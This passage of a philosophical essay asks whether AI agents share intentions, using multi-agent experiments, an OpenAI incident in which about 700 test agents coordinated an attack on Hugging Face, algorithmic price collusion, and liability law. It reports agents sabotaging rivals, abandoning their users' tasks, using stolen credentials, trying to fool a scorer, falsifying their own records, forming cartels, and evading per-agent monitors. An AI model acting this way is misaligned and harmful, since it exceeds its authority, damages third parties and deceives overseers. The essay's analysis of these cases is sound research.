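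| | Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that failed, no tools | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| The same, after telling the model that it can't act between messages | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Responses that failed, with a scheduler | 14.8% | 3% |
| Feasible promises made without using the scheduler | 7.6% | 1.2% |

An empty promise is poor evidence that an agent lacks an intention, because the agent may be mistaken about what it can do. A woman who doesn't know that someone has stolen her car may sincerely promise to drive a friend to the airport, and fully intend to do it. The second row suggests that the small models often made this kind of mistake, since giving them the facts alone removed nearly half of their failures.

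The last row is more informative because these models had the right tool and said they would act, but didn't set the reminder. Someone who intended to send it would normally have done so. Telling the models how their software worked didn't reduce these cases, but such cases were already fairly rare. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly avoided the problem by declining when it had no tools. With a scheduler, it set up the task in about a third of its responses and often asked for details first.

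The 45.9% failure rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests themselves, and the small models failed on those much more often than on requests from real voice assistants. Their automatic checker also tended to find too many failures. Removing every failure that human readers would dispute lowers the rate to about 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the checker and one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

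The test covers single responses, so it can't show whether an agent that sets a reminder would protect it later against a conflicting request. It also concerns promises to a user, not plans that two agents make together. The missing intention might matter less on Gilbert's account, since Ned and Olive shared an intention to reach the top of the hill even though neither of them personally intended to. But they had expressed a readiness to commit themselves, and presumably they really were ready. The sceptic will doubt that a model is ever ready in this sense.

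### When a group is more than its parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Riedl looks for signs of unity in the behaviour of the whole group. Ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are, and they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

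Agents that all think alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. In an example from Riedl's summary of the work (2026), the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 6, the sum is 60, which is too high. The group can go back and forth forever unless some agents guess higher than others.

Riedl measures whether the group as a whole carries information that its members don't carry separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins match. One coin tells us nothing about the lamp, but the two together tell us everything. Information of this kind, which only the combination provides, is called synergy. One of Riedl's tests compares the group with its members like this:

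S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here V is the group's error in a round, X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses (measured from an equal share of the target), and I is the information that one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the total we get by adding up the information from each member's guess.

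GPT-4.1 agents played in 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl found evidence of synergy under all three prompts, but it comes from pooling many groups. By the measure in the formula, only about 3.5% of individual groups showed synergy at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. The prompts affected the groups' behavior more clearly. Personas gave the agents more stable differences, and the instruction to think about others increased these further. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted how the group would do next only when the agents had that instruction. Yet the groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts.

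The details suggest that this falls short of a crowd becoming a team. Under the third prompt, a third agent's guess added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl explains that the agents, which can't observe each other, align with the group's overall result and don't form ties to particular partners. In this respect they are like shopkeepers who all adjust to the same market price.

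The lamp example shows that synergy can't establish a shared intention, because two coins have synergy too. Riedl also notes that synergy arises in very simple systems and warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from it. His test is useful for identifying groups whose members' behaviour fits together, but a shared intention is only one possible explanation for the fit.

Agents can succeed together even when no one has told them they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents pursued their own tasks with access to a common store of notes. An agent that saw another's entry almost always read it, in 213 of 215 cases in one version of the experiment. Success depended heavily on an ordinary instruction about workflow. Without it, three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents that found the store empty at the start never wrote down their own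 intermediate results. According to the study, its measurements don't establish that the agents intended to coordinate.

A designer can also supply some of what is missing. *PieArena* (2026) describes a harness for negotiating agents that has two such modules. A "shared-intentionality" module helps the model track its partner's perspective and preferences, and another sets goals for each round. If an intention is whatever plays the right role in planning, it needn't be inside the model. The model and its harness might together have the intention, just as the forgetful man's plan includes his note.

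### Agents that build a game and agents that fight

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which the agents could talk freely and work for hours. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a code repository, to which they submitted changes for merging. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of roles, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad.

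In groups of 80, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only agents based on Sonnet 5 both merged often and did substantial work on shared files.

Anthropic takes the separate files as a sign that the agents hardly worked together. That may be right, but the agents could also have divided the work as part of a joint plan, as two people might when they paint different halves of a house. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether an agent helped or changed its plans when another agent's part went wrong, which the proportion of merged changes doesn't show.

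In another experiment, three agents based on the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They soon started sabotaging one another, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript one so that a rival's script would not target it.

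Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent taking control by force or didn't end within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language made the program fastest. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The agents that lost accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

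The tournaments are better evidence of a shared intention than the other experiments. The tournament agents worked out what the others were trying to do, bargained over a procedure and kept to the outcome even when it went against them. The negotiating agents often failed to keep to such outcomes. But if the tournament agents did share an intention, it led the losers to abandon what their users wanted.

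The 98% figure is weaker evidence of shared intention than the tournaments, because Anthropic also counts a run as a truce if all the agents agree to stand down. Agents trained to avoid damage might each do this for their own reasons. Anthropic tested only its own models, each against copies of itself, and didn't compare them with people in the same position. The quotations from the agents' reasoning help explain particular runs but don't show how common that reasoning was.

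### Copies of one model

Copies of a model often act alike even when nobody asks them to. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they could write about anything.

A common cause is enough to explain the matching branch names. The agents ran on the same model and had similar instructions, so they were likely to produce similar results without responding to one another. If one of the 18 agents had picked another name, the rest would presumably still have picked "mvp-game-loop". The agents may well have shared an intention to build a game, since their instructions told them to work together, but the matching names are no evidence of it. If anything, the names show that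 the agents hadn't yet coordinated, because a team doesn't need 18 branches for the same job.

Acting alike is often a disadvantage. Two identical agents cut off in Lewis's telephone example would follow the same reasoning and both ring back. The agents in Riedl's guessing game have the same problem. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Success at a task that requires agents to act differently is therefore better evidence of coordination than success at one that only requires them to act alike. However, a harness that assigns roles can also produce success at the first kind of task.

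Copies of a model can each have exactly the same intention without sharing it. Two men who both intend to marry the same woman have very similar intentions, which makes them rivals. The agents with different target languages were also copies, and they attacked each other because their instructions conflicted. A copy's intentions depend on its context as well as on the model, so identical models can easily have plans that don't mesh.

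Butterfill's plural subject strategy allows two people to have one intention between them. This is harder to apply to copies of a model, because each run computes its own state. If the copies all keep returning to the same task description, however, the description partly functions as an intention for all of them, and editing it would redirect the whole group. The description resembles a common plan in Salomone-Sehr's sense more than a set of we-intentions in Ludwig's. It would explain why the copies' actions fit together, but it would not give any copy an intention about the others.

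A common cause doesn't rule out a shared intention either. Sisters who grew up in the same house may think alike and still plan a holiday together. An agent that knows it has copies could also expect them to reason as it does, see that sending thousands of requests would block the system for everyone, and send only a few. The agents in the job queue evidently didn't do this. If they had, each would have acted on what it expected the others to do, though that alone might amount only to a coordinated intention.

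Results from the negotiation game suggest that being alike doesn't help agents plan together. When the agents' best plans conflicted most, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 80% of the maximum joint score, compared with 68% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 64% for two copies of Sonnet. Mixed pairs didn't always do better, and when there was less conflict, a weaker partner could worsen a stronger one's performance. To test whether a group of copies shares an intention, and not only a common cause for their behavior, one could change a single copy's instructions partway through a task and let the others discover the change. If they share an intention, the others should adjust their own plans or at least try to bring the changed copy back to the original plan.

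## The Hugging Face attack, pricing algorithms and responsibility

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They either carried out one attack together or hundreds of separate attacks in which they used one another's discoveries.

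The two main accounts of what happened are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

### From a request for help to an attack

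Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from these 198. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help in a shared storage system, and other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, this message board held over 70,000 messages and files.

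The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they set out to fool it. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

The next morning, the first agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and much more computing budget left. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. The agents also developed rules for shared work, which let an agent own a job, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal.

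On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next day it got data out of the company's servers, where the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% before this breakthrough to over 90% within hours. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

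### Rain in the park

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, and most had the same problem with the scorer. They could all have read the news of a way in and separately decided to use it, just as the people in Searle's park all run to the same shelter when it rains, without acting together.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

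| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

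People can share an intention for different reasons, so the last row need not count against a shared intention. José and Marta can walk to the bank together even if each only wants to get some cash. For Bratman and Ludwig, a shared intention depends on whether each agent intended the attack to succeed partly through what the others intended and did.

Some agents do seem to have worked with each other in this way. Coordinators divided the attack into "lanes", and agents specialised in them. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

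The best evidence of shared intention comes from another project on the board. Only one member of a team, B, was supposed to write to a particular file. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over and held off writing to the file. If an intention is whatever plays the right role in planning, we would expect agents who share one to notice when another's part goes wrong and step in, as D did.

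The team's rules also seem to have guided D, since D looked for a way to respect them even when breaking them would have been quicker. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher about access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

Other agents ignored the rules. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking a group's work despite requests to pause them. Agents can share an intention despite such conflicts, like Ludwig's siblings, who occasionally undermine each other while doing a job together. But the conflicts suggest that the attackers were several teams whose plans only partly meshed. The case for shared intention is therefore stronger for some of the small teams than for all 700 agents.

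The agents didn't have to know one another individually to meet Ludwig's conditions, since each could think of the rest as "the agents on this board". But his account requires each attacker to have intended that they all carry out the attack by a shared plan, and an agent that only wanted to look around on Hugging Face's servers might not have.

The agents' own words are limited evidence that they shared an intention. Some called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but people can call themselves a crowd without acting together. The agents constantly wrote "we", but often meant only one agent. For example, an agent that was considering giving up its own run for the others wrote that "we" had a very large budget left and that the sacrifice would help the "team". Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers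 doing it". A pedestrian can similarly cross at a red light because everyone else is crossing, without sharing an intention with them.

### Promises, warnings and assignments

Gilbert would look for commitments the agents made to one another. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task but might help the others. It then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it to go ahead, arguing that it had little to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and added "please honor commit". The first agent mentioned fairness in its reasoning and decided to keep its promise, though METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

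This resembles Marta's demand that José keep walking. But it concerns one experiment, and the second agent also appealed to the benefits, which it could have done without any commitment. To show that all 700 attackers had a joint commitment, we would need evidence that they had expressed their readiness to one another. Their posts could provide this, but the board also let agents post under each other's names, and an agent wouldn't be committed by a post that an impostor wrote in its name. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after an accidental impersonation on 13 July.

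The agents also did much of what Cohen and Levesque expect of teammates. When one found that its stolen credential no longer worked, it posted this on the board, although it no longer needed the board. Another volunteered for an experiment that might crash it, and it never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Tambe's first simulated pilots, by contrast, waited indefinitely for a scout that had crashed.

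On Salomone-Sehr's account, agents act together if a common plan explains why their activities fit together. The coordinators' assignments explain this for many of the agents in the attack. An agent that took on a lane without caring about the whole attack would be like the assembly-line worker in his example. Shapiro's account is stricter because it requires common knowledge and the peaceful, open resolution of conflicts, so it is doubtful whether the agents that ignored requests to pause meet it. Both accounts also presuppose that the agents act intentionally.

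By contrast, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers gave each Claude agent only a harmless-looking part of the work. The agents were therefore like the strangers who fill in a grid from a caretaker's notes.

### Which records would decide?

The message log is the most useful record for Gilbert and Shapiro, because it shows what the agents told one another and who assigned work to whom. For Ludwig and Bratman, we also need to know why each agent did its part. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is far more than investigators of human conspiracies usually have. But these records have several weaknesses:

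- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but says that it could have missed subtler ones.
- Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity.
- The investigators couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They worry that these agents exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

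Running an attacker again from the same point, but telling it that another agent's part had failed, would be more informative than further reading. It would show whether the attacker helped, changed its plan or carried on regardless. But METR couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The next best option is to find every case in the transcripts where one agent's part went wrong and count how often others responded, which would show whether D's behaviour was typical.

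### How prices can rise without communication

The attackers exchanged thousands of messages. Pricing programs can produce a coordinated result without exchanging any. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets its price once a day. Their daily profits, in hundreds of dollars, are:

| | Second station charges a high price | Second station charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
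| **First station charges a high price** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **First station charges a low price** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

On any one day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But suppose each uses a program that charges the high price until the other station undercuts it, and then charges the low price for three days. A station that undercuts the other earns 14 on the first day and at most 6 on each of the next three, for a total of at most 32. It would have earned 40 over the same four days by keeping its price high. Neither station gains by undercutting, so drivers keep paying the high price.

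A programmer could write this strategy, but programs can also learn something similar by trial and error. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their simulated market, two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each based its choice only on the previous round's prices and learned from its own profits. Each unit cost 1 to produce. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly to about 1.92.

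The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

So Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under monopoly. In the main experiment it averaged about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and hadn't merely failed to learn how to compete.

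The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. For firms that change their prices once a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, though they could train their programs in a simulation first. In later experiments by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, agents based on large language models reached high prices much faster.

The learning programs in the 2020 experiment expressed no readiness to commit themselves, and it is doubtful that either had an intention about the other. Gilbert and Ludwig would therefore deny that the programs fixed prices together. But the programs avoided price cuts much as Salomone-Sehr's subway passengers avoid collisions. If his account applied to such simple programs, they might count as acting together.

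### Why competition law asks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court said in 1984 that proving one requires evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices". A concerted practice needn't involve an agreement, but the Court of Justice has held since 1972 that the firms must knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

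These requirements resemble a shared intention more than a shared rule. They exist partly because firms have to be able to react to their competitors. A petrol station owner who sees the price across the road go up and raises hers too is doing what sellers normally do, and a court could hardly order her to stop looking at the other station's sign. Both legal systems therefore allow firms to adapt independently to their competitors, even if prices rise as a result.

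Under European law, courts can infer participation from very little communication. In *Eturas*, decided in 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. This standard is weaker than the open expression of readiness that Gilbert requires, but it still requires a message.

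If two pricing programs separately learn to set high prices, nobody designed them to collude, and the firms never communicated, it is hard to find a conspiracy or a concerted practice. Buyers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, but on the usual reading of competition law neither firm has done anything illegal.

The outcome is less clear when competitors use the same supplier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict how the company uses such data. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

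Some states have since passed their own laws. California's, which took effect in January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms but still mostly concerns their use in a conspiracy or to coerce others. New York's, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates rents among several landlords. A landlord can break this law without speaking to another landlord, so for rents New York comes closer to treating a shared rule as enough for liability.

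Agents that can talk may leave more familiar evidence, such as messages that show an agreement. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude agents formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training from a later model. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, firms can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set their prices, just as they can't blame an employee under their control.

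### Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

Outside competition law, the usual question is who has to compensate the victim. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) denies that current AI systems form we-intentions, but thinks Bratman's conditions can help courts answer this question by finding the point at which a person and an agent stopped working to the same plan. Existing tort law would still supply the rules about who pays.

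In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it, so his plan and the agent's didn't mesh. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job and whose client usually isn't liable for those choices. The developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if the software let it make large financial commitments without asking. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent spend his money as it chose.

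Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with one of its own to an employee who leaves work to run a private errand. An employer isn't normally liable for harm done on such an errand. The user therefore wouldn't be liable either, but the developer would be, for selling a product that could change goals in this way.

Yao discusses one person and one agent rather than hundreds of agents, but the distinction still helps to classify the attackers. An agent that broke into Hugging Face to pass its own test was using unauthorised means to pursue roughly the goal it had been given. An agent that gave up its own task for the collective was pursuing a goal that nobody at OpenAI had set. In both cases, whether or not the agents shared an intention, Yao's reasoning implies that responsibility lies with OpenAI, which had developed the models, deployed them and set the tasks.

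What OpenAI knew beforehand matters more. According to the technical report OpenAI published alongside its shorter account, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared storage system. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible hadn't understood the board's significance, and admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signs. A court could consider whether OpenAI was careless without deciding what the agents intended.

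Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or unreliable logs against the company that controlled the logging. This would give companies a reason to keep the records needed to find out whether their agents acted together.

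Shared intention could affect who is liable when the agents belong to different companies. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of American tort law, someone can be liable for harm that another person causes if the two act under a "common design". Suppose one company's agent steals a password and another company's agent uses it to copy a supplier's records. If the agents' common design counts as their companies' design, each company may be liable for the whole theft. If only people can have such a design, and nobody at either company had heard of the other, the supplier needs a separate argument against each company, perhaps that one designed its agent badly and the other failed to supervise its own.

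### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Companies can't avoid such cases just by making each agent safe. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. One of these is corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct an agent or shut it down. Suppose each of ten agents stops when told to, but also restarts any other agent that has stopped. Someone who shuts them down one at a time will never stop the whole group, even though no agent resists its own shutdown.

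A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time can similarly miss a plan that is visible only when the records are combined. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Anthropic's safeguards because each agent's part looked harmless. The same problem arises with the pricing programs, since neither can keep prices high unless the other responds in the right way.

The Hugging Face attack is a less clear example. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the attackers may not have been safe individually. The board did give them abilities they lacked alone, because they could use one another's discoveries. But it is hard to say how much the coordination helped. METR notes that some of it may have distracted the agents from their goals, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer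 during the period METR studied.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by making its agents as cooperative as possible. Anderson also warns against the opposite extreme, because agents that refuse to give up their own goals may sabotage each other or resist correction. He points out that developers' published safety reports contain very few tests of groups. A company that runs thousands of its own agents on a shared system can run such tests, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for what the group does. When the agents belong to many companies, as in a market, no single company may be able to test the group.
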